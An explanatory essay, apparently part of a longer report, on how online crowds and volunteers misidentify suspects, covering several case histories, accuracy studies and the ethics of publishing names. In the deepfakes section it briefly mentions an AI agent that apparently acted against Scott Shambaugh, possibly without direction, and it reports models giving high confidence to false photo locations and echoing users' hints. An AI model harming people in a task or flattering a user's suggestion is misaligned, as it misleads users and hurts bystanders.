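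The police had named neither man in connection with the bombing. Tripathi's name never went out over the scanner, according to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*. An officer had spelled out the surname Mulugeta over the radio that night, but for an unrelated reason. One minute before the false tweet, Hughes had praised people online for trying to "be right, not first". He probably meant it, which makes the case more worrying, because good intentions did not prevent the error.

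Slate (2013) warned the same day against treating the scanner as confirmation, noting that police were repeating things from Twitter on the radio. Yet it accepted that the false names had been on the scanner, a claim that was part of the rumour.

Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the accusation and 4,485 that corrected it, roughly five to one. The collection missed some tweets because of outages and a rate limit, and it included only those containing a few words such as "Boston" or "bomb", so the true totals were higher. Corrections had begun to overtake the rumour before the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, shortly before 7 a.m. That announcement ended most of the spread within a few hours. By then Tripathi's family had received angry messages on the Facebook page they had set up to find him.

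The editor of STATter911, a news site about the fire service, faced the same problem after the Capitol riot and handled it better. People across the country sent him Quintavalle's name, but tips from people who have all read the same post amount to one source. In *Twitter sleuths wrongly accuse retired firefighter in Capitol riot attack on police* (2021), he explains that the story was tempting because Quintavalle's son was a police officer and Quintavalle himself had appeared at a rally in support of the police. No official had confirmed the name, so the editor published nothing and spent two days deleting comments that contained it.

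Brown removed web pages that mentioned Kharbouch, and accounts with millions of followers presented this as a cover-up. His lawyers said the pages came down as a precaution after influencers began attacking him. Cercone could not establish exactly when the pages disappeared, but a university spokesman also described such removals as a normal safety measure. The accusation against Kharbouch seems to have caused the removal, in which case the removal was not evidence for it.

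The same applies to reports of police interest. The conservative commentator Jack Posobiec wrote that, according to a source, Providence police were looking into Kharbouch. The report may have been accurate, because Kharbouch's lawyers said they had answered official questions about where he was on the day. But the police may have asked only because so many people were naming him.

### The rush to name someone

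Each of these errors takes time to discover, and crowds rarely wait. In Minneapolis, the officer's correct name was available about a day after the shooting. Within hours, the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, mentioned that a vehicle had dragged the same officer in an earlier incident. The next day her department confirmed that she meant one in Bloomington, Minnesota, in June 2025, according to Fortune's *ICE shooter in Minneapolis identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026). Prosecutors had charged the driver in that incident, and the court file contained the injured officer's name, Jonathan Ross. The name was missing from the 13-page indictment but appeared in hospital photographs, the witness list and the jury instructions, according to a report carried by ArcaMax, a syndication site.

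The officials' statements pointed to one event, and the court file named the officer injured in it. This reasoning could have failed if officials had confused two officers, but that was unlikely, and it did not involve anyone's face. The department still refused to confirm the name when Tuquero asked. The Intercept (2026) credits the Star Tribune, which users were accusing of a cover-up, with publishing the name first. The newspaper's reporters were paid professionals, but a patient volunteer could have done the same because federal court filings are public.

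The department withheld Ross's name to protect him, saying it would not "expose" him. This protected him for about a day, and other people were harmed partly as a result. Official silence will not stop people guessing when millions have watched a video. Still, officials are not to blame for what strangers write, and an early announcement can also be wrong.

At Brown, the useful information came from someone who did not try to name anyone. A man known publicly only as John wrote on Reddit's Providence forum that police should look into "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental". He posted this on 15 December, the day the X account began accusing Kharbouch. He had seen the car's driver near the campus before the shooting, according to WUNC's *A Reddit post helped find MIT and Brown shooting suspect* (2025). Other users urged him to contact the FBI, and he said he did. Police learned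 of the post on 16 December, and John approached officers in the street the next day.

Once police knew which car to look for, they searched the records of AI-powered cameras that read licence plates. *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the cameras had recorded the car at least 14 times. Until then the cameras had been of little use, because they track vehicles and the gunman had left on foot. On 18 December police found Claudio Neves Valente, a former Brown student, dead in New Hampshire. They also suspect him of killing a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, said that the tip "blew this case right open", and the police affidavit supports the part about the cameras. John's contribution is well established, but he was a witness who reported what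 he had seen, so his success is little evidence of how reliable people are when they work only from pictures online.

His post was a lead that police could test against records, and a mistake about the car would at most have led them to question an innocent driver, whereas Kharbouch received death threats. Muslim Advocates' *Mustapha Kharbouch Responds to Anti-Palestinian Online Smear Campaign* (2025), a statement by his lawyers, argues that the accusations probably also distracted the police. The lawyers have an interest in saying so, but they had dealt with police inquiries about him, and the head of the state police also complained that online rumours had not helped. After Neves Valente's death, the user who first posted Kharbouch's photograph denied having accused him and claimed to have written only that he fitted the description.

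Rules against naming suspects work only if they are enforced. Reddit had banned posting personal information years before the Boston bombing because, as it admitted in an apology quoted by The World (2016), hunts of this kind often pick out innocent people. The forum set up to find the bombers also had a rule against naming suspects without evidence, but its moderators left up a post naming Tripathi.

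In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) count four misidentifications in Boston, presumably Tripathi, Mulugeta, Barhoum and Zaimi, and link them to a crowd that wanted to solve the crime, not just supply information. They studied the volunteers who later searched for the Capitol rioters. Many of that group's posters told readers to send names to the FBI and not to post them, but Yu and colleagues found no explicit mechanism to stop anyone from posting them. Moderators of the Providence forum remembered 2013 and were wary of witch hunts, and O'Brien found harmful accusations largely absent there; Kharbouch's accusers were mostly on X.

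### Deepfakes and AI agents

A deepfake usually gives investigators no suspect's face to compare, so they look for similarities in usernames, writing habits or contact lists, which can mislead just as facial resemblance can. Shared spelling mistakes are weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person if an investigator found them by searching a whole school's posts for the closest match.

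Names are especially misleading with AI agents, because an agent's operator can give it any name or let it choose one. The name "MJ Rathbun" led Scott Shambaugh's readers only to a long-dead zoologist, but if a living programmer had shared the name, that person might have been blamed.

A convincing deepfake can also get the wrong person blamed without any investigator, as the cloned voice at Pikesville High School did. Like the users who trusted Grok's picture, the people who threatened the principal mistakenly relied on AI-generated evidence that pointed to a person.

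Searches for the people behind deepfakes may also have wrongly named the Estonian businessman and the graduate acquitted in the Seoul National University case. Neither error is proven, since the businessman's case rests on his own denial and an acquittal doesn't establish innocence. No online crowd was involved in either search.

Most victims of sexual deepfakes are private people whose cases never attract wide attention, so there is much less pressure to name someone quickly. Shambaugh's case did attract that attention. If he had published the clues he withheld about the operator, his readers could have started searching for a match among thousands of innocent people, much as others had searched among Chicago's firefighters.

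## How accurate volunteers are, and what can be measured

The accusations against David Quintavalle and Mustapha Kharbouch show how crowds come to name the wrong person. Neither those accusations nor the convictions in the Seoul National University case show how often crowds or private investigators name the right one. Calculating that rate would require a count of attempts, and none seems to exist for volunteers who investigate AI-enabled harms. Researchers have, however, measured some of the skills these volunteers use, such as matching faces and locating photographs.

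### Precision, recall and calibration

Reliability can mean precision, the share of named people who are responsible for the harm, or recall, the share of culprits whom the investigators find. Suppose a group takes on 100 cases with one culprit each, names 20 people and is right about 15 of them. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 15%. It could raise its precision by naming only the people it is surest about, but it would then find fewer culprits.

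Tristan Lee, cofounder of the non-profit investigative outlet Decoherence Media, used cautious settings when he built a face-search site from about 25,000 images in the US government's Epstein files, then reviewed the pictures by hand. He told Indicator that the settings produced far more missed matches than false ones, and that leaving someone unidentified is much better than misidentifying them. He did not say how many errors of either kind he found.

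Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If investigators say they are 80% sure of each of 50 names, about 40 should turn out to be right. Even a group that is often wrong can be useful if it is well calibrated, because the police can then tell its strong leads from its weak ones. A calibration test needs estimates like Scott Shambaugh's, who said there was a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. But one estimate isn't enough for a test, and nobody has been able to establish whether the agent did act without direction.

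### Why famous cases give no rate

Most volunteer investigations leave no public trace. A victim who suspects a classmate, checks and drops the idea has no reason to tell anyone, and a group that sends its tips privately to the police may never publish them. Reporters hear about cases where volunteers correctly named someone the police had missed, or where an innocent man received death threats, but rarely about searches that led nowhere.

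Confirmation is also inconsistent, because it usually requires the police to act, and volunteers often take up a case because the police have not. If every police station had kept turning Kim away, her identification of the pupil would have been just as accurate, but nobody could have counted it as a success.

Suppose volunteers send the police 100 names, and the police look into 30 and confirm 27. Precision is 90% among the names the police checked, but across all 100 it could be anywhere from 27%, if every unchecked name is wrong, to 97%, if every unchecked name is right. The 90% is probably too high for the full list, since the police are more likely to pursue a name that comes with good evidence, but these figures don't show by how much.

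A group could measure its accuracy by writing down every name it seriously considers, with the probability that the name is right, before anyone confirms or rejects it. It would also need the police to report back on what they found. Even then, it would take a long time to learn much. A group that was right about 18 of its first 20 names could have a true precision anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

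### Volunteers at scale and students under supervision

Yu and colleagues studied the Sedition Hunters' search for the Capitol rioters, one of the largest volunteer investigations on record. They collected 321,662 tweets that 65,282 users posted under the group's hashtag in the year from 12 January 2021. Only 7.87% of the tweets contained new content, and the rest were retweets. In the retweet network, 63% of accounts were linked to just one other account, and 1.6% were linked to more than ten. Many fewer people were therefore investigating than taking part.

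The group tracked suspects by label, using either the FBI's own, such as "244-AFO", or nicknames based on appearance, such as "#lordlonghair". Volunteers collected pictures under each label in shared spreadsheets and on purpose-built websites, one of which placed more than 8,000 videos on a map in time order. Labels let hundreds of people work on one man's movements without guessing who he is, and if they mix up two men, they haven't named an innocent person.

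Labelling and the request to send names only to the FBI probably improved precision, but Yu and colleagues did not measure precision. They call the group successful because arrests and court cases used its findings. The names went to the FBI in private, so the tweets can't show how many the volunteers sent or how many were wrong. The more than 840 arrests by June 2022 don't show how accurate the volunteers were either, because the FBI had many other sources.

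In *OSINT Research Studios*, Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024) tried a more controlled arrangement in which professionals directed a trained crowd. Thirty computer science students at two universities spent half a semester learning to search social media, check sources and locate photographs. Five professionals, including a fact-checker, a police officer and a human rights investigator, then each brought a real investigation to a 75-minute class. The students worked in small teams and entered their findings in a shared spreadsheet, where the professional could comment while they searched. The students made 196 submissions over the five sessions.

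The police officer wanted pictures and videos taken in a particular mountain range between certain dates. An open appeal to the public had brought in 15 leads, and the students made 29 submissions. The officer said one person would have needed at least a full day to do what the students did in an hour. Thirty students working for an hour is about 30 hours of labour, so the gain was probably more in speed than in efficiency.

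The professionals were pleased, but reported that only a fraction of the submissions were exactly what they wanted. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the findings were correct. The students earned course credit, so they were not quite volunteers. None of the five tasks was to name an unknown offender.

The students also rated each submission from 0 to 2 on how specific, relevant and verifiable it was. The average scores ranged from 1.67 to 1.93, and between 58% and 82% of submissions in each session received full marks on all three. Two of the professionals thought the ratings fairly accurate. But if most submissions receive full marks, the ratings are little help to an investigator choosing which to read first.

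### Matching faces

The closest thing to a measured success rate for volunteers comes from people who identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. *Photo Sleuth* (Mohanty, Thames and colleagues, 2019) describes a website where anyone can upload a portrait, tag details of the uniform and receive a list of identified soldiers with similar faces. The user then decides whether any of them is the same man.

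In the site's first month, users matched uploaded photographs to 88 soldiers, and a historian on the research team reviewed every match. In 51 cases, users had evidence beyond the face, either a name written on the photograph during the war or an identical print already in the database. The historian judged 50 of those matches right. Of the other 37, the historian judged 25 right, or 68%. With so few cases, the true rate for matches without such evidence could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 80%.

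One collector, David Morin, matched a portrait of an unknown officer to William Baldwin, who served in a New York regiment. He hesitated because the photographer worked in New Hampshire, but further research showed that Baldwin grew up there. Months later, one of the researchers came across another print of the same portrait with Baldwin's name on the back. This tested the match, since the print could have carried a different name.

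Even so, these users had advantages that someone hunting an anonymous offender lacks. Many had decades of experience, and they were in no hurry. They matched 119 unknown portraits and left another 602 that they uploaded unidentified, although many of those soldiers may have had no other portrait in the database.

Some of the same researchers then tested how well people choose among the faces that such software suggests. In *Second Opinion*, Mohanty, Abdol-Hamid and colleagues (2019) took five portraits whose subjects they knew and assembled five candidates for each: another photograph of the same man and the four most similar wrong faces from the search. They recruited 300 paid online workers, who each compared one pair of faces, and ten people with long experience of identifying Civil War photographs, who saw all five candidates. The last column of the table divides the rate of accepting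 the right face by the rate of accepting a wrong one.

| Who judged | Accepted the right face | Accepted a wrong face | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One online worker | 52 of 60 | 138 of 240 | 1.5 |
| Six workers, simple average | 10 of 10 | 25 of 40 | 1.6 |
| Six workers, each "no" counted four times | 10 of 10 | 9 of 40 | 4.4 |
| One experienced identifier | 10 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 20 |

Individual workers accepted more than half of the wrong faces, and averaging six workers' opinions hardly helped. Pooling worked only when the researchers gave extra weight to people who saw a difference. They chose that weight after seeing the votes, so a fresh test might give a worse result. The experienced identifiers did far better, although the figures rest on only five portraits.

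The experienced identifiers saw the workers' opinions before giving their final answers. None of them changed a decision, so their accuracy stayed the same, but on average they rated the task as easier afterwards, and several said they felt more confident.

*SleuthTalk*, a later project from the same line of research, gave small groups a private place to argue about a match before publishing it. Yuan, Mohanty and Luther (2026) recruited six participants, who started nine projects with invited collaborators. Only one project reached the level of agreement needed to publish a name, and its creator did not publish it. In three others, most or all voters rejected every candidate. Participants again said they felt more confident than when asking for opinions on social media. Nobody knew who the men in the photographs were, so the study can't show whether the groups' caution prevented errors or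 made them miss correct matches.

Masks and time pressure make faces harder to match, and the crowd in Minneapolis was dealing with both. In *Mask-up* (2024), volunteers matched a masked face to the right unmasked photograph between 35% and 43% of the time, depending on race and sex. Under time pressure the rate fell to 31%.

Training can help. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) summarises earlier research in which trained examiners and people with unusual natural talent were better than others at comparing strangers' faces. Inexperienced reviewers also improved when researchers told them to concentrate on particular features, and a volunteer group could easily give its members the same instruction.

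### Locating photographs

Unaided people are also poor at judging where a photograph was taken. In *An Analysis of Human-centered Geolocation* (2017), 153 people looked at photographs of people and chose the city from a list of 12. They were right 12% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Four people who could consult labelled examples reached 21%. But the study tested first impressions, and volunteers who locate photographs seriously use maps, satellite pictures and street-level imagery.

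PhotoMappers volunteers locate photographs of disasters for emergency managers. They mapped 457 images in three days during Hurricane Ian in 2022, and a central team reviews each location before anyone relies on it. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, tested AI methods on the project's archive. The best combination of methods ranked the correct place first for 40.9% of the photographs and in its top ten for 69.5%. The test appears to have used the volunteers' reviewed locations as the correct answers, so it doesn't measure the volunteers' error rate.

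Locations have an advantage over face matches because other people can check the reasoning. A volunteer can point to a road sign, a roofline and a bend in a river, and anyone can compare them with a satellite picture. *GeoRC* (2026), which compared AI models with three expert players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, argues that the two groups may differ little in accuracy, but that the experts' reasoning is much easier to audit. The models' explanations often included details that were not in the picture.

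Volunteers should be especially careful when they ask an AI model to confirm a location. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a photograph had been taken within 150 metres of a named place. When a model accepted a false location, it gave a confidence of 0.8 or higher in 83.8% of cases. In another test, the researchers gave the models a true but imprecise hint that the photograph was taken "near" a landmark. When the picture had few readable clues, the models largely repeated the hint, so their answers were typically as far from the true location as the landmark was. If a chatbot confirms a place that a volunteer suggested, its answer may not be independent evidence.

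### What a match is worth

Suppose volunteers have a clear picture of an offender and run it through a face search covering a million people. The software finds the offender if they are among the million, and wrongly matches only one in 10,000 of the others. It will return about 100 innocent people along with the offender, so if the volunteers know nothing else, each match has about a 1% chance of being the offender.

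Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a person did it by how many times likelier that evidence is if they did it than if they did not. The match alone gives odds of 1 to 100. Suppose one of the matched people also owns a distinctive bracelet like the one the offender wore, and that the culprit is 100 times likelier to own one than anyone else on the list. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. A second clue of the same strength raises them to 100 to 1, or about 99%.

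The multiplication works only if the clues are independent. A post that only repeats the first clue multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the culprit is in the database. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the match alone has about a 0.5% chance of being right. One strong, independent clue raises this to 33%, and a second raises it to 98%. In either case, it takes two such clues to make a reliable attribution.

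The ratios measured in *Second Opinion* can be used in place of the bracelet, because the participants were judging faces that software had already picked out as similar. If an experienced identifier accepts a match that has a 1% chance of being correct, the probability rises to about 17%. If one online worker accepts it, the probability rises to about 1.5%. So even an expert's opinion that two faces match is far from enough to justify naming someone found in a search of that size.

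None of these studies tested victims who investigate their own cases, who often start from a much shorter list of suspects.

### Police face searches

The police also make this mistake. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues name nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a face search (*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, 2026). In each case a witness had picked the person out of a photo lineup, a set of pictures that usually includes one suspect and several people known to be innocent. In many such cases the witness's choice appears to have been the only evidence.

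In these cases, a witness's identification is only partly independent of the software's match. The software selected the suspect because he looked like the offender, so a witness who picks him may only be noticing the same resemblance.

Researchers had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of similar men. After a short break, the students saw a lineup of six pictures, one at a time. Some lineups included the man. In others, the researchers had replaced him with the closest look-alike that face-recognition software could find in a collection of police booking photographs. Students picked the innocent look-alike in 8% of these lineups when the collection held 500 photographs, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held about 24,000. When the right man was in the lineup, they picked him about 54% of the time.

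Witnesses were therefore less than three times as likely to choose the right man as the best look-alike among 24,000. If the original match gave a 1% chance that the man was the right one, a witness's choice would raise that to under 3%. The students who picked someone were also somewhat more confident with the largest collection than with the middle one, although more of them were wrong. The participants were students and all the faces were of African-American men, so the exact figures may not hold for real witnesses. But real searches cover far more people. Police in Michigan searched 49 million photographs in the case of Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested, and the examiner chose the ninth picture on a list of 243.

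Since 2026 Indiana has barred police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless other evidence also points to that person. Volunteers could sensibly require other evidence too before passing on a name found this way.

We can't calculate an error rate for the police from the nine arrests, for the same reason we can't calculate one for volunteers from famous misidentifications. Nobody knows how many face searches led to the right person, and the list leaves out any innocent person who pleaded guilty or never found out about the search.

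### Comparing volunteers with a stalled channel

The official figure closest to recall is the clearance rate, such as the 77% that South Korean police reached for online sex crimes during the 2024–25 crackdown. It doesn't measure precision, because it counts suspects caught, not convictions. No equivalent figure exists for volunteers, and a comparison would be misleading anyway, because volunteers often take up cases in which the police have already failed.

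The fair comparison is between volunteers and what the stalled channel would have done in the same cases. Suppose the police have closed 100 cases and volunteers name someone in 20 of them, with a precision of 68%, the rate for face-only matches on the Civil War site. The volunteers would name about 14 culprits and 6 innocent people, while the police would have found no culprits and accused nobody. Volunteers who are less precise than a good detective could therefore still help 14 victims, but they would also accuse six innocent people.

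The police might also have solved some of the cases later, for instance once Telegram began to answer Korean requests for data. If they would have caught five of the 14 culprits anyway, the volunteers found nine who would not otherwise have been caught and five sooner than the police would have. The harm from the six wrong names depends largely on whether they reach a crowd or a detective who can rule them out.

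## What is owed to the person accused

A detective given the wrong name must follow rules that protect that person, but an online crowd does not have to. Under these rules, known as due process, the accused should be told of the accusation and the evidence, and be able to respond before anyone decides. Whoever decides should have no stake in the result. The accuser should have to meet a set standard of proof, which is close to certainty for a criminal conviction and more likely than not for most civil claims. The accused should also be able to appeal and have mistakes corrected.

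Constitutional guarantees of due process mostly bind states, so a Reddit user who names a neighbour does not breach the neighbour's constitutional right to a hearing. This can change when the police direct a volunteer. American courts, for example, may treat a private person as the government's agent if officers ask for or encourage a search, and the constitutional limits on police searches then apply. An officer can't avoid needing a warrant by asking a volunteer to guess a suspect's password. Just sending in a tip does not normally make someone an agent.

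Ordinary law governs private accusers. Defamation law protects reputation, and privacy law can cover true statements about someone's private life. Harassment law covers repeated unwanted contact. Data-protection law limits how people collect and use personal information. The European Union's data-protection law exempts purely household activity, but not publication to an unlimited online audience.

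Volunteers who search leaked databases also risk taking on legal duties. In April 2026, the Supreme Court of Korea ruled in a case about a gambling site that people who process illegally circulating personal data for their work can have the same duties as any other data controller. It is less clear whether an unpaid investigation would count as work.

### The Idaho professor

In November 2022 someone stabbed four University of Idaho students to death in Moscow, Idaho. About two weeks later Ashley Guillard, a Texan who posted tarot readings on TikTok, began accusing Rebecca Scofield, a history professor at the university, of ordering the murders to hide an affair with one of the victims. The two had never met. Police arrested Bryan Kohberger that December, and he pleaded guilty in 2025.

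Scofield sued for defamation, and a federal judge ruled in her favor in June 2024. On 27 February 2026 (Local News 8, *Psychic TikTok influencer ordered to pay $10M in damages*, 2026), a jury awarded her $10 million, ten times what her lawyers had requested in closing. East Idaho News' *Tarot TikToker must pay $10M to professor she accused in Moscow murders* reports that $7.5 million of this was punitive. KIVI's *University of Idaho Murders* attributes $6.5 million of the total to the murder accusation and $3.5 million to the affair accusation.

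Guillard told the jurors that she believed everything she had said, but sincere belief did not protect her. A volunteer who trusts a bad face match is probably just as sincere. Scofield testified that the videos had caused severe anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and nerve pain, and that she felt she had "lost ownership of my face and my name".

The award came more than three years after the first video, and few individuals could pay $10 million. Guillard kept posting accusations until August 2025, more than a year after the judge ruled against her.

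### Digital Prison

Digital Prison was a South Korean website that published the names, photographs and phone numbers of alleged sex offenders, child abusers and murderers. Its anonymous operator argued that light sentences embolden criminals and that criminals fear exposure most, according to Aju Daily's *Debate erupts over website exposing personal background of criminals*. In July 2020 a Korean court refused to extradite the operator of a huge child abuse site to the United States and freed him. Many Koreans were delighted when Digital Prison then published his details. Between March and August, Digital Prison's operator exposed about 120 people in more than 170 posts on the site and social media, according to Kim's *What Do You Think About the Arrest and Indictment*.

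The site Digital Prison accused a psychiatry professor of trying to buy sexual exploitation material. He received more than 100 calls a day from strangers before police cleared him, according to The Korea Times' *'Digital Prison,' means to get justice, or breeding ground for false accusations?* (2020). The site also claimed that a 20-year-old student had edited a female acquaintance's face into pornographic pictures, much as people now do with AI. He denied it, and died in September 2020, apparently by suicide.

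The Star's *‘Digital Prison’* (2024) calls the student "falsely accused", but the reports from 2020 record only his denial, so the professor's case is the clearer example of a mistake. The student's case is disturbing whether or not he was guilty, because he died before any court had considered the evidence.

Police caught the operator in Vietnam that month with Interpol's help, and his four-year prison sentence became final in December 2021. The charges included violating the personal information law and reposting details of six people from the official sex offender register, so republishing a name is not always lawful, even when an official source has already published it.

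Korea's internet regulator ordered a block on the Digital Prison website on 24 September 2020 (The Star, *South Korea blocks access to 'Digital Prison' website*, 2020), but two days later the site was back at a new address (Song, *'Access Block' Digital Gyodoso Reopens as Announced*). A second operator had promised to name people only on clear evidence, such as court rulings. When the site returned again in May 2024, its operators also promised "solid evidence", but they listed people who had not been charged and described some as "presumed (with certainty)" to be guilty (The Asia Business Daily, *Digital Prison Reopens, Revealing Personal Information of 100 People*). These promises give the accused little protection because the operators judge the evidence themselves.

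### Bad Fathers

Bad Fathers had much better evidence. From July 2018 the site listed parents who had not paid child support, relying on court orders and similar documents supplied by the other parent. Koo Bon-chang, who handled reports and complaints for the site, went on trial for defamation in January 2020. Prosecutors argued that nobody had checked the facts with the parents listed. According to Han's *Let's Find the Bad Dads Who Don't Pay Child Support*, the defence replied that the site used objective documents, accepted corrections and removed people as soon as they paid. All seven jurors voted to acquit, and the judges agreed.

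An appeal court convicted Koo in December 2021. The Supreme Court of Korea upheld the conviction on 4 January 2024, leaving him with a suspended fine of 1 million won (about $760), according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds guilty sentence for operator of website blacklisting child support* (2024). A parent who had supplied information received a 700,000 won fine.

The truth of the listings was not a complete defence, because Korean law punishes even true statements online if the speaker intends to defame. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. A purpose in the public interest normally rules out intent to defame. The jury had found such a purpose, but the Supreme Court concluded that the site existed mainly to shame individual debtors into paying.

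The judgment also describes mistakes. One listed parent had gone to court because of money trouble and was paying the reduced amount the court had set, 300,000 won a month instead of 1 million. Another was a mother whose payments were not yet due. When she complained, Koo told her he could take down her photograph only if her former husband asked. The husband had meanwhile advertised her listing on Instagram with hashtags including "fun" and "revenge".

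The Supreme Court compared the site with official schemes for naming debtors, including one that parliament had created for child support in 2021.

| | Official list under the 2021 law | Bad Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be listed | Parents who still did not pay after a court ordered their detention | Parents reported by the other parent, with documents showing a duty to pay |
| Chance to answer | At least three months | None before publication |
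| Who decided | A review committee | The site, on one parent's evidence |
| What appeared | Limited details, no photograph | Name and photograph, often with workplace or phone number |
| Removal | On grounds set by law | When the other parent confirmed payment |

The court ruled that slow or weak legal remedies do not give people an unlimited right to publish names, though it did not expect a private site to match official procedures. Asking each parent for their side would have taken the site little effort and would probably have caught both mistakes.

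Open Net Korea (2024), a free-speech group that filed a constitutional complaint for Koo, makes a strong case against the law itself. It argues that criminal law shouldn't protect a reputation that depends on hiding the truth. It also points out that the jurors and the appeal judges reached opposite conclusions about the same site, so speakers can't tell in advance what counts as the public interest. In 2021 the Constitutional Court voted only five to four to uphold the general offence of defamation by true statement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Implications of the Constitutional Ruling on 'Defamation by Fact Statement'*.

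Activists who reopened the site's successor say that the offence gives debtors leverage. Financial News' *Like Kim Dong-sung, Who Sued His Ex-Wife for Defamation* (2026) reports that some offer to withdraw a defamation complaint if the other parent accepts less child support or none. Police concluded that a former speed skater's ex-wife had committed defamation by giving his details to Bad Fathers and talking to the media, but prosecutors decided not to put her on trial. Deepfake victims in Korea risk the same treatment if they name someone, even correctly. But the objection to punishing true statements does not excuse the two mistaken listings, which misled readers.

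### The argument for publishing a name

People who defend publishing a name when officials stall usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The harm is continuing.
2. No authority will act in time to stop it.
3. The evidence that this person is responsible is strong.
4. Publishing the name will stop the harm.
5. Nothing less harmful would work.
6. Therefore, publishing the name is justified.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that publication prevents more harm than it causes, including to the accused person's family and to the victim. Someone could accept all five premises and still think it wrong to expose a 15-year-old to thousands of strangers over one picture.

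Some harms are continuing. A child needs support every month, and a deepfake chat room can humiliate people for years. In the Miryang case, by contrast, Korean YouTubers named men accused of a group sexual assault that had happened 20 years earlier. Officials had failed badly. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that prosecutors dropped the cases against most of the boys and that judges rejected even the lenient sentences proposed for the rest. But naming the men two decades later could only punish them. Financial News reports that a man who reposted the names said he did so because the perpetrators deserved punishment, and that the trial court treated this as private punishment and rejected his public-interest defence.

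Victims often have good reason to believe that no authority will act. The Supreme Court accepted that child support cases took too long and that courts seldom granted or enforced detention orders. Kim reports that Korea's sentencing commission found that only 12% of people prosecuted for making or distributing child sexual abuse material from 2014 to 2018 went to prison. But a suspended sentence is different from a stalled case, because the court has acted. Digital Prison's operator objected mainly to lenient sentences, and published details of judges he thought too soft.

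It is also hard to know that officials will never act. Four police stations turned away the victims in the Seoul National University case before a specialist unit took it over. Victims can't be expected to foresee that, and help that comes after years of abuse is a poor defence of the system. Still, victims turned away by one police station can try another unit, consult a lawyer or ask a court to order a trial.

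The evidence is usually the weakest part of the case against the accused. Bad Fathers listed people unfairly even though it had court documents naming the debtor. Investigators of an anonymous deepfake usually have to infer who ran the account, and may rely partly on screenshots that anyone could forge.

The strength of evidence required depends on what publication can achieve. If publishing a wrong name does nine times as much harm as publishing the right one prevents, publication does more good than harm only when the name is more than 90% likely to be right. If publishing the right name stops the harm in only half of cases, the threshold rises to about 95%. Even the users of the Civil War photograph site fell well short of both thresholds when they had only a face to go on.

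Bad Fathers is the best evidence that publishing names can stop a harm. Many parents paid after the site listed them, and the Supreme Court credited it with helping to bring about the change in the child support law. But those parents could end their exposure by paying. A person named as the maker of a deepfake can't recall copies that others have saved, and may delete evidence before the police see it. Defenders of Digital Prison argue that naming deters other offenders, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

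Publication can also hurt the victim. After Digital Prison named a medical student accused of killing his girlfriend in 2024, personal information about her, his parents and his high school teacher began to spread too. Someone who identified herself as the woman's sister asked people to stop. In Miryang, the victim's family said the YouTubers had not told them about the videos, and the family wanted them removed. The argument for publishing a name is weakest when the publisher has not asked the victim.

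The hardest question for the critics is whether a less harmful step remains. The Supreme Court rightly said that Koo could have drawn public attention to unpaid child support with statistics or anonymous cases, but statistics would not have made any particular father pay. The activists' case is therefore strongest when a court has already established the debt, nobody will enforce it and a child is going without. Even then, the site could have given each parent a few weeks' warning, which might have persuaded some to pay without publicity.

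For most AI-enabled harms the argument fails because the person's identity is in dispute. The Star quotes the lawyer Huh Joo-yeon, who understands the wish to see offenders exposed but warns that a private leak may name an innocent person and that the damage is hard to undo. Huh also thinks officials should explain why when they refuse to name a suspect. Korean police can ask a committee to approve publishing the name and photograph of someone suspected of a serious crime, but in the medical student's case they chose not to and gave no clear reason.

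### Telling the police, the public or both

Volunteers can pass a name to the police without publishing it. Won Eun-ji in effect did this when she led officers to the man behind a Telegram account. If the police find that the volunteer was wrong, the innocent person may face some questions, but strangers won't have their phone number.

Suppose that questioning an innocent person does half as much harm as catching the culprit prevents. Giving the police a name is then worthwhile if it is more than one-third likely to be right. This threshold stays the same even if the police ignore most tips, because an ignored tip neither helps nor harms anyone. A wrongful arrest would do far more harm than questioning, so the volunteer should tell the police how weak the evidence is. Knowingly naming an innocent person to the police is a crime in many countries.

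Volunteers can also publish their findings without naming the accused, as Scott Shambaugh did. They could report that a chat room exists, that the police have closed three complaints about it and that the evidence points to someone at a particular company. This puts pressure on officials and lets other victims come forward.

A post can identify someone without naming them. In a small town, "a 34-year-old music teacher" may describe only one person, whom residents would recognize. The Supreme Court made a similar point about workplaces. Naming a specific employer narrows the search to a small group and exposes the person to the people they depend on. Volunteers should ask whether a colleague or classmate could work out who is meant, and remove details until they couldn't.

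### Safeguards before publication

Professional newsrooms usually have the most safeguards. A reporter normally asks the accused for comment, an editor reviews the evidence, and a lawyer may read a risky story. Readers can complain to a named organisation that has money to lose. Bellingcat added the Estonian businessman's denial to its article on Clothoff. These safeguards can fail, as when the New York Post put two innocent young men on its front page. They also don't remove the legal risk of accurate reporting. In June 2026 Korea's Constitutional Court agreed to consider a petition from two reporters held liable for factual reporting that mentioned an entrepreneur's past convictions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court to Hear Journalists' Petition Over Defamation Liability for Reporting Facts*.

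Organised volunteer groups can easily adopt some of these practices. They can use nicknames for suspects, as the Sedition Hunters did. A group could also require a second member to work through the evidence without seeing the first member's conclusion, since a reviewer who already knows the name will tend to look for reasons to agree. The group should record the reviewer's doubts and include them when it passes on the name.

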